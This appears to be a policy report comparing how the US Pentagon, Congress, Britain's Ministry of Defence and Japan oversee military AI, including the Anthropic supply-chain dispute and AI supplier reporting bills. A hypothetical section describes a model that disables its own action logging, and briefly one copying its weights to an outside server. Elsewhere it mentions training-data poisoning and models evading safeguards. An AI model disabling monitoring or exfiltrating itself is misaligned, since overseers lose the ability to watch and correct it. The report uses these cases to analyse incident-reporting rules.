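The Pentagon's best argument is that relying on one company's model is a risk even if the model has no technical flaw. A military that builds its planning around the model depends on the company for new versions and for permission to use them. If the company decides during a war that a mission breaks its terms, commanders have to stop, argue or breach the contract. People could die if the model refuses a request in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon believes that the law and elected leaders, not a private company, should decide what the military may do.

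Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily disagree about what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers in Anthropic's limits, perhaps at a critical moment. Officials already struggle to decide when a drone counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's own directive. Some limits come from Claude's training, so changing the contract would not remove them. The government also argued that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products.

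Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the appeals court's April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News. A think tank aligned with Trump has since supported the Pentagon in court, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose, as Foretek reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

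Anthropic replies that its limits reflect what it knows about how Claude fails, and that it never tried to block a particular operation. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else. In its petition for a rehearing, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, is among those supporting the petition.

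Dependence is a good reason to insist on "all lawful uses" and to leave a supplier that refuses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Dependence is a weaker reason for the designation, because the law allows one only when no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the Pentagon already had Gemini on GenAI.mil and contracts with two other companies. The point about other contractors' products has some merit, but Michael's memo did not raise it.

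The government's later conduct also counts against the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it.

Legal commentators have mostly criticised the designation. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, observed that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship. Writers for the legal site Lawfare saw the designation as an attempt to intimidate the other leading AI companies. On the right, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* also criticised the label, calling it "plain old bullying".

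Lawyers who advise contractors have worried more about the precedent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the 2018 act could now reach any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) pointed out that the government needed to win only once to put contractors at risk. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

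The precedent could also make AI harder to evaluate. Amodei told a customer that his product was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is what an evaluator would want a developer to say. In its contracts, the Pentagon asks AI companies to forecast their models' risks, and companies that watched this dispute may be less candid. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about such risks.

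### The effect on the government's own testers

Trump's order in February also reached agencies that evaluate AI. The NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on detecting dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's models. It also issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Lin does not say in the ruling whether these orders affected the joint project on nuclear risks.

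*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some NSA staff could no longer use the model. At the time, the agency was helping to set the threshold for covered frontier models, which is harder without access to the best current one. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by exempting testing from supplier bans, because evaluators most need access to the products their ministry considers dangerous.

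It is not publicly known how long the NSA's loss of access lasted or how many people it affected. The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because the Commerce Department's export controls had already cut off Mythos that month. The department partly restored access on 26 June, but it is unclear whether the NSA was among the organisations it listed. By August, Defense One was describing the NSA's tests with versions of Mythos, so at least part of the agency probably regained access within several weeks.

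## Rules that Congress sets for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

The Pentagon could act against Anthropic because it was Anthropic's customer. Congress can use the same buying power more predictably by setting in law the conditions that AI companies must accept to sell to the military. The Pentagon writes each condition into its procurement rules, contracting officers put it into the contracts, and a company that breaks the condition risks losing its contract.

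The public may also benefit. Procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to build in security from the start, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for some of those wins. A company that guards its model weights more closely to keep a defence contract also makes them harder for criminals to steal, unless it applies the extra protection only to a special government version.

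These rules do not apply to companies that do not sell to the Pentagon, however dangerous their models are. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, has the same limit. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing, but it does not stop criminals from downloading DeepSeek's models.

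Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the military. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. These requirements come close to the licensing system that the June 2026 executive order ruled out.

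### The defence act for fiscal 2026

The act became law on 18 December 2025. Its AI provisions mostly require the Pentagon to write rules, so suppliers' obligations depend on whether officials complete those rules.

| Deadline | Section | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security |
| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | An update to Congress on security rules for suppliers |
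| June 2026 | 1533 | A team to assess AI models |
| 31 August 2026 | 1512 | A report to Congress on the department's AI security |
| 31 January 2027 | 1535 | A report to Congress on the most advanced future AI |
| June 2027 | 1533 | A framework for assessing models |
| 2028 | 1533 | Assessments of the major AI systems |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) covers the Pentagon's own practice. It requires a policy against threats specific to AI, such as tampering with a model or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The August report had to identify gaps in the department's defences and assess the risks of the AI software its staff use, including software they use without permission.

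Section 1513 applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a security framework that covers insider threats, poisoned training data and incident reporting, among other things. It must then change its procurement rules to make suppliers follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable AI, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. According to Ferraro's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon must also build the framework into the programme that certifies its contractors' cybersecurity.

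Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update but none for the framework. It also requires the Secretary of Defense to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives officials a lawful reason to write light rules. The section places no new duty on any supplier until officials change the procurement rules.

Section 1533 is the closest the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act comes to ordering an evaluation of the Pentagon's AI models. It creates a team from across the department, led by the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, to develop a framework for assessing the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists what the framework must contain, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements.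 AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. The team closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

The choice of leader matters because the CDAO's main job is to speed up AI adoption. IAPS, a think tank that had earlier proposed a similar team, recommended in its *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption* that the director of DOT&E be a co-chair and that the team include staff from the civilian institute that is now CAISI. That would have been a stronger check, at least before DOT&E lost most of its staff. Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, predicted that the meaning of "trustworthy" AI would depend on who defined it. Engineers would stress technical security, troops would want tools they were willing to use,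 and lawyers would emphasise human control.

Section 1535 creates a steering committee to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach human-level general ability. The deputy secretary must send Congress the committee's findings by the end of January 2027, according to Harper (2025). In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research welcomed the committee's duty to look for ways to preserve commanders' ability to override an AI system.

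The first four deadlines in the table have passed. Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires the Pentagon to publish what it gives Congress, so outsiders may not learn whether it met them. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the assessment team.

Hegseth has pushed officials in the opposite direction. He set up a team to remove obstacles to AI, including testing, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team can waive requirements not set by statute.

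Congress therefore had good reason to put its requirements in statute, where Hegseth's team cannot waive them. But the act lets the Pentagon decide what the framework contains, and Lawfare warns that the framework may focus less on safety than the act's text suggests. Lawfare expects more agreement on cybersecurity, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely.

### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

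Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the largest suppliers to report their security practices and problems directly to the Pentagon. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

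The secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. Suppliers would then have to disclose who can access their model weights and how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft. They would also report known or suspected incidents such as espionage and sabotage. Vincent notes that they would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour by the models. A company would submit this information with its bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

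Model behaviour is relevant to a bill about insider threats. Apollo Research points out that a malicious insider could poison a model's training data so that the model pursues aims its users did not intend. A company that sees its model evading a safeguard may not know at first whether the cause is sabotage or ordinary training.

A supplier would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security, such as the theft of model weights, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The supplier would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, starting when it discovered that the issue was material.

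These deadlines come from the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill goes further in regulating the Pentagon itself. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that recommends targets, before troops used it in operations. Directive 3000.09 requires no such approval.

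### A supplier whose model evades a safeguard

Suppose a company has a $150 million Pentagon contract, spends well above the bill's threshold on research, and is testing a new, unreleased model. On day 1, a tester finds that the model switched off the software that logs its actions, then finished its task. On day 4, engineers reproduce the behaviour, find it in the version the Pentagon already uses, and conclude that it is material.

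No general federal rule currently requires the company to tell the Pentagon about the problem. Defence contractors must report cyberattacks on computers that hold protected military information, but this was not a cyberattack. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. California's safety reporting rules for large developers do not require a report to the Pentagon either. The redacted parts of the company's contract might require one. Otherwise the company may tell the Pentagon or CAISI voluntarily, mention the problem in its next safety report, or say nothing.

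Under the Banks and Gillibrand bill, the company would have to report the behaviour by day 11, seven days after it judged the problem material. It would also have to include the evasion in its next 90-day certification. If the model had instead sent a copy of its weights to an outside server on day 1, the company would probably have had to report by day 4, because this would resemble theft.

A company could delay the seven-day limit by postponing the finding that starts it. Gillibrand's June bill handles this better because its limit starts when the company discovers behaviour that Pentagon guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. In this case, that could be day 1, so the report would be due on day 8. The June bill also clearly covers any model the contractor develops, while regulations under the newer bill would have to settle whether an unreleased model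 counts.

Under the June bill, such a report would describe the incident and when it happened, the model and test environment involved, the possible effect on military missions, and what the company had done to contain the problem. The company would not have to show that the new model was safe. The bill's reporting rules set no acceptable rate of evasion and do not require the Pentagon to stop using a model after a bad report.

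Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a stricter arrangement in May, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Large developers would have to pass a review of their models' hacking and weapons abilities to be eligible for government contracts. CAISI would lead on the requirements and a new Commerce Department office would enforce them, so the Pentagon would not control the test.

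### Where the bills stand

The Banks and Gillibrand bill is in the Senate Armed Services Committee. Part of the idea might become law through the annual defence act. According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks worked on language for that act that would require the government's AI contractors to report potential insider threats.

The House's draft for fiscal 2027, which a subcommittee released in May, included its own reporting programme. It would cover any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or starts to perform materially worse. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could all make protected reports. Under the draft, the Pentagon would not take action over a contract because of a good-faith report "alone", so it could still act if it cited another reason as well.

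The House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee approved a version in June, but a vote to begin debate on it failed in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lawmakers were still arguing over the act on 5 December, partly about military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

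If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would lapse too. Jack Reed, who criticised the cuts to DOT&E, is in line to chair the Senate committee that would consider any successor.

### Cost, dependence and staff

Suppliers worry about the work involved. The Wiley alert, which represents contractors' interests, calls the House draft's definitions "incredibly broad" and predicts that companies will hesitate to show the government unfinished models. That would be a loss, because faults are easiest to fix before release. The Senate bill limits the burden by covering only very large contracts, and its advice on reducing insider threats would be voluntary. But a smaller firm that builds on another company's model could also be covered, and it may never learn the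 results of the developer's tests. The regulations would have to require the developer to share them.

A supplier could also stop working with the Pentagon. The largest of the 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million, while a developer that meets the bill's research threshold has spent at least five times as much in three years. Losing the Pentagon's money would hurt, but many such companies could survive it. The Pentagon would find it harder to replace them, since the government is, in Plummer's words, "a 'taker,' not a 'maker,'" of this technology. A reporting duty alone is unlikely to drive many suppliers away, because they would mostly be describing internal security programmes they already run. A strict limit on model behaviour would be more likely to drive them away.

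The Pentagon's dependence on its AI suppliers could also make it reluctant to enforce the rules. An office that must field new models within 30 days has little reason to act on a report that would delay one. Under Gillibrand's June bill, the reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic before the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Companies that test thoroughly find more problems, so a buyer that punishes companies for reporting problems will favour those that test less.

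Banks treats the Pentagon's dependence on its AI suppliers as the reason for the bill. In a letter to Hegseth on 7 October, he argued that as the department relies more on these companies, their insider threats become "a direct risk to military operations". He cited a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of economic espionage, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The letter identified no new case at any of the Pentagon's current suppliers. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". If the department would rather ignore a problem, the bill's main protection is that the secretary must notify Congress, because the committees could then ask what the department had done.

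Routine paperwork should be manageable, since the eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May would together file about 32 certifications a year if all were covered. Judging whether a strange behaviour endangers a mission is much harder and needs specialists the department already lacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that some analysts worry that moving the CDAO lower in the department signalled less attention to AI. Congress has protected one group of experts by barring the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a formal certification.

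Banks's letter asked for a briefing on the extra money and staff needed to counter insider threats. Without those resources, the Pentagon might struggle to understand the reports it received. A notice of an acute risk would still start the seven-day deadline for telling Congress, so the committees could hear about a dangerous fault before the department understood it.

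## Britain's Ministry of Defence and its in-house safety regulator

Britain's Ministry of Defence writes its own rules for military AI and has an in-house regulator, the Defence Safety Authority (DSA). The DSA can order part of the armed forces to stop a dangerous activity, a power DOT&E lacks. The DSA grew out of the loss of an aircraft whose safety paperwork was complete.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

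On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. A military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, according to The Independent.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. It ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire.

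The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a leading aviation lawyer, to review what had gone wrong. He published his findings on 28 October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in an extract published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It missed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have identified both risks and prevented the loss, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

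Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case therefore documented a conclusion that had already been reached. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes it as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one. The independent adviser did not prevent this, so a ministry that wants a real check needs someone with the authority to reject a safety case.

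### A regulator inside the ministry

In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. In 2015 it merged the authority with its other safety regulators to form the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), as Lord Levene had recommended in a 2011 report on defence reform. According to the Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*, the DSA also took charge of inquiries into safety-related deaths and major losses of equipment.

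The DSA's independence rests on a charter from the Secretary of State for Defence. Under the Ministry of Defence's *DSA Charter* (2015), the director general answers to the secretary, which keeps the DSA separate from the people who run operations and buy equipment. Anyone who disputes an enforcement action appeals to the director general, so a commander cannot simply ask a superior officer to overrule the inspectors. The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) also requires the DSA to be free of "undue financial, political, or operational pressures" and the ministry to give it enough resources.

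These protections have limits. The director general must be a senior military officer, and so comes from one of the services the DSA regulates. The DSA is also still part of the ministry, and the defence secretary issues its charter, so a later secretary could presumably change it without asking Parliament. DOT&E has a firmer legal basis in an act of Congress, but Hegseth still removed most of its staff.

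The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) can demand repairs, restrict operations and take a problem to ministers. Its strongest tool is a notice that prohibits an activity. In the year to March 2026 the Military Aviation Authority, now part of the DSA, used one to halt all crewed flying at an air force unit. Outside regulators have less power over the ministry. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety in Britain, cannot prosecute the ministry and can only issue notices or a formal censure.

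### What the regulator's record shows

The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) is unusually blunt for a defence ministry document. The DSA rated eight organisations on a four-step scale from "substantial" to "unsatisfactory". For safety, it rated three "moderate" and five, including the army and the navy, "limited". It rated all eight "limited" for environmental protection.

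The DSA's orders do not always lead to quick repairs. The regulator began 20 enforcement actions during the year and closed 11, so the number outstanding rose from 35 to 44. At that rate, clearing the list would take four years even with no new cases. One notice, to the organisation that runs the navy's support ships, has been open since 2021. The DSA attributes part of the backlog to fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design and fund. The number of open recommendations from accident investigations, however, fell from 467 to 394.

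The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) found that accidents usually happen because people do not apply existing rules, rather than because rules are missing. It also found that organisations too often treat committees and internal reports as proof that they have controlled a risk, a finding similar to Haddon-Cave's on the Nimrod safety case. The ministry's senior safety committee had taken little visible collective action on the previous year's report.

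The navy's submarine force is the best evidence that the system can work. The DSA raised serious concerns about it in the previous report and has since described the navy's response as "first-class", with better evidence and closer attention from leaders. The DSA can stop an unsafe activity by itself, but it depends on commanders and budget holders to fix the cause.

### The ministry's rules for AI

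In June 2022 the ministry published a defence AI strategy and a policy called "Ambitious, safe and responsible". It developed the policy's five ethical principles with a government advisory unit, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Under these principles, the ministry committed to considering how AI affects people, keeping humans responsible for it, making sure the people involved understand it, reducing bias and unintended harm, and showing that it is reliable.

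The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions for staff. It covers target-recognition software, planning tools and language models used in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. Its scope is much broader than that of the American Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons.

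Every major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send a yearly statement, backed by evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Seventeen organisations have appointed these officers, including the three armed services and the procurement agency. The officers set up the checks but do not test or certify systems, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

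Each use of AI also needs an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, such as the army |

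AI that contributes to the use of force needs special attention, as do novel or contentious uses. If the ethical risk is high enough, the project team must refer the system to the ministry's AI policy unit.

The directive distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do. But its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that cannot meet a requirement may assess the extra risk and plan how to comply later. This is realistic for new rules, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular system has met them.

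### A target-spotting aid under the directive

The British army is already buying software of this kind through a programme called Asgard. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies, including Anduril and Helsing, to develop its decision-support tools over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The ministry says Asgard will help troops find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. Critics warn that faster targeting will kill more civilians.

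The directive would clearly cover an army aid that scans drone video, marks likely enemy vehicles and suggests which to attack, leaving each decision to an officer. The project's leaders would have to get legal advice at the start and, unless the risk was low, tell the army's responsible AI officer about the project. They would also have to identify everyone the aid could affect, including its operators, nearby civilians and the people the army would attack.

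The ministry bases the level of approval on a rating of residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If the aid marks 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong, five wrong targets remain when officers catch 90% of the mistakes, but 25 remain when officers are rushed and catch only half. A team that assumes careful officers could give the aid a lower rating and avoid sending it to the second permanent under secretary. The Patriot shootdowns are a good reason for the team to measure how well officers catch mistakes under pressure before relying on them.

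The developers must then define the conditions in which the aid should work, perhaps daylight over open farmland with a particular camera. An independent team must check the aid on data kept separate from the developers' own, as under DOT&E's manual. Testers must try the aid in normal conditions, at the limits of those conditions and beyond them. In thick smoke, for example, the aid might behave safely by warning the officer that it cannot identify anything. The developers must also include any new dangers from the AI in the safety case for the wider system.

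The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it suggests that a new system might be acceptable if it performs at least as well as what it replaces. That comparison could mislead the army if the aid also works faster. If human analysts and the aid each wrongly identify 3% of vehicles, but the aid lets the army examine ten times as many, it will also produce ten times as many wrong identifications. The comparison should therefore cover total expected harm as well as the error rate.

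After approval, the army must keep monitoring the aid's performance and the conditions in which it operates. If the developers retrain it on pictures from a desert, they must test its new abilities and check that it still recognises vehicles on farmland. If the aid behaves unacceptably, the army must withdraw it until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. The public part of the directive does not specify who can order the withdrawal. That person may be a commander who relies on the aid in battle.

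### How far the safety regulator can reach

The DSA has no power over AI as such. Its charter covers health, safety and environmental protection. JSP 936 does not name the DSA as an assessor or approver, and it gives no role to UK AISI either. Like every other major organisation in the ministry, the DSA has its own responsible AI officer.

The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) can still act when AI creates a physical danger that it already regulates. Its Military Aviation Authority regulates a drone whether a person or a computer flies it, and other DSA regulators cover explosives, vehicles and ships. If the safety case for an AI-controlled drone did not deal properly with the AI, the DSA could require improvements or stop the flights. It can also allow experiments. In the year to March 2026, it gave part of one command special clearance to test and field small drones quickly.

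The target-spotting aid is a harder case, because software on an officer's screen cannot itself collide with anything or explode. If it marks a bus as a military truck and an officer orders a strike, commanders and military lawyers would judge whether the attack was legal. A safety regulator would probably have no authority to withdraw the aid before such a strike. If the mistake killed British troops, the DSA might investigate, since it runs inquiries into safety-related deaths.

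The case for giving the DSA a role in AI is that it already has inspectors, operational independence and the power to stop an activity, none of which the responsible AI officers have. The main objection is its limited capacity. The DSA reports a shortage of qualified staff across almost all defence activities. The spread of small drones has already put what it calls "disproportionate pressure" on regulators, because many of the units now flying them know little about aviation rules. Its latest annual report has no section on AI, but it warns that hurried purchases of new technology have led the ministry to accept equipment that breaks the law.

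Deciding how many wrong targets are acceptable is also a military and legal judgement, for which safety inspectors have no special training. A narrower power would let the DSA check whether the army had tested the aid as JSP 936 requires, and suspend its use if the evidence was missing, without deciding what the army may attack.

### The rules in use

The ministry's own review, published in October 2025, described its use of the rules as at a "formative stage". Every responsible AI officer identified a shortage of skilled people as the biggest problem. The review concluded that checks were keeping pace with the amount of AI each organisation used, but it relied on the organisations' own statements. Its closing summary promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them.

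An ethics panel that includes academics and critics has advised the ministry since 2021 and had met ten times by the time of the review. It has helped shape the principles and discussed real projects, but it does not approve them.

Outside researchers have found similar gaps. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow analysed the text of the directive, JSP 936, and identified eight areas of difficulty, including how people work with AI and how much evidence is enough. They concluded in June 2026 that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods and guidance, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Because they did not follow a project through the directive, they could predict where staff will struggle but not measure how often they do.

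CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the ministry has not yet turned its duty to monitor AI after delivery into specific contract terms. Suppliers may therefore have little obligation to help with monitoring. If a target-spotting aid became less accurate, the army might need the manufacturer's data and engineers to find out why.

Parliament has struggled to find out what the ministry is doing with AI. A Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to "proceed with caution" and called for democratic oversight. The government replied that its approach was already cautious. In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee reported a gap between "rhetoric and reality" in Britain's military AI, according to Computer Weekly. The committee focused on skills and industry and left the ethical questions to the Lords. Emma Lewell-Buck, who presented the report,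 told MPs that the committee still lacked "a clear picture" of the ministry's AI work (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Emma Lewell and Dave Robertson*, 2025).

The second part of JSP 936, which contains the method for rating ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for military AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot see the boundary between "major" and "severe" risk, which decides whether a project goes to the second permanent under secretary. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, has since published a practical handbook for developers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The directive requires a review at least every two years, so one was due in November 2026, but no revised edition appears to be public.

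The next edition may have to specify how much a human must do. In June 2026 officials were considering whether to drop the expectation that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). That month the head of the armed forces announced a task force to deliver AI faster. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has since told Parliament that weapons which find and attack targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Like the American directive, his wording doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each target.

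*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing compulsory, so the larger gap is that nobody outside the organisation buying the AI has a clear duty to confirm that the tests took place. The article also stresses Britain's reliance on American technology. JSP 936 requires a responsible AI officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, which will be difficult if the supplier won't explain how it trained the model.

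### Japan's review before development

Japan's defence ministry decides earlier, under 2025 guidelines that sort planned AI equipment by risk and require a review before development begins. This can save money, since officials can reject a bad idea before anyone has built it, and it avoids the pressure to approve a finished weapon. But a review at that stage can judge only the design and intended use, not how often a target-spotting aid would be wrong, so the ministry would still need to test the equipment before and after it entered service.

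On 27 November 2026 Japan's defence ministry added a broader document, the Defense AI Vision, whose five principles include human authority over decisions and compliance with international law. The ministry does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate outside human control, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*. It also wants to avoid depending too much on any one company or product, the problem that the Pentagon cited in its dispute with Anthropic.

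## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases vary most in whether the person who decides also wants the system, and in what follows when the system does badly.

| Case | What officials assess | Who decides | Does the decider buy or use it? | After a bad finding | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office (DOT&E) | Major weapons, some with AI | The Secretary of Defense, after DOT&E reports | The secretary's department does, but DOT&E does not | Production can continue, but Congress learns of the finding | Little, since the annual reports moved to a restricted network |
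| Review of autonomous weapons | Weapons that choose their own targets | Three senior Pentagon officials | Yes | The weapon stops unless it gets a waiver | The directive, but no approvals or refusals |
| Commercial models the Pentagon buys | Mainly data security | The Pentagon, led by the CDAO | Yes | No published rule | The plan for a test system, but no accuracy results |
| Civilian institutes (CAISI and UK AISI) | Dangerous abilities of frontier models | The developer, after the institute reports | The developer sells it, and the institutes do neither | The developer may fix the fault or release the model anyway | British findings in companies' reports, but no CAISI test reports since June 2026 |
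| NSA review of frontier models | Hacking ability | The NSA's director | Yes | Up to 30 days of government access, formally voluntary | The executive order, but not the framework or the results |
| Designation of Anthropic | Trust in a supplier | The Secretary of Defense | Yes | A ban from Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work | Court rulings that describe the evidence |
| Congress's rules for suppliers | Suppliers' security | The Pentagon, under statute | Yes | Possible loss of contracts, once the rules exist | The statutes, but not necessarily the Pentagon's reports |
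| British Ministry of Defence | Military AI, rated by ethical risk | The service or a senior official, depending on the risk | Yes | Withdrawal until a review | Part of the directive |

In most of these cases, the body with power over a system is also its customer. DOT&E and the civilian institutes do not use the systems they test, but they cannot block them. Britain's Defence Safety Authority (DSA) is independent of equipment users and can halt an activity, but only when the danger is physical. The ban on Anthropic was the heaviest penalty but had the weakest technical evidence, a four-page memo with no test results.

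### What gets in the way

An agency may judge an AI system too leniently if it wants to use it, or too harshly if it wants to keep the system to itself, as the NSA might. US Cyber Command, the military's force for hacking and network defence, has long shared a commander with the NSA. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command's first AI officer told a panel that part of the military's purpose is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". That attitude, though reasonable in a fighting force, is a poor one for an office that decides how much danger the public should accept.

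Using a system also gives an agency a reason to test it well, because its own people suffer when it fails. This incentive was not enough with Patriot, whose weaknesses had shown up in exercises and tests before the war. The memo on Anthropic is the clearest sign of a conflict of interest affecting a finding, because its author was negotiating with the company at the time. There is no comparable evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for its own benefit. The Pentagon's planning for future AI has a similar weakness, because most members of the steering committee that Congress created for it lead organisations that will use the technology. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee consists mainly of senior deputies from the services, under secretaries and officials such as the head of the CDAO.

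Evaluators also depend on the leaders whose decisions they check, and this has done the most visible damage. DOT&E's basis in statute did not stop Hegseth from cutting most of its staff, so a statute seems to protect an office's existence better than its staff. The White House stopped CAISI's reports, and the NNSA paused work that used Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests undermine trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. The DSA has not had a comparable cut, though its charter is legally weaker than DOT&E's statute.

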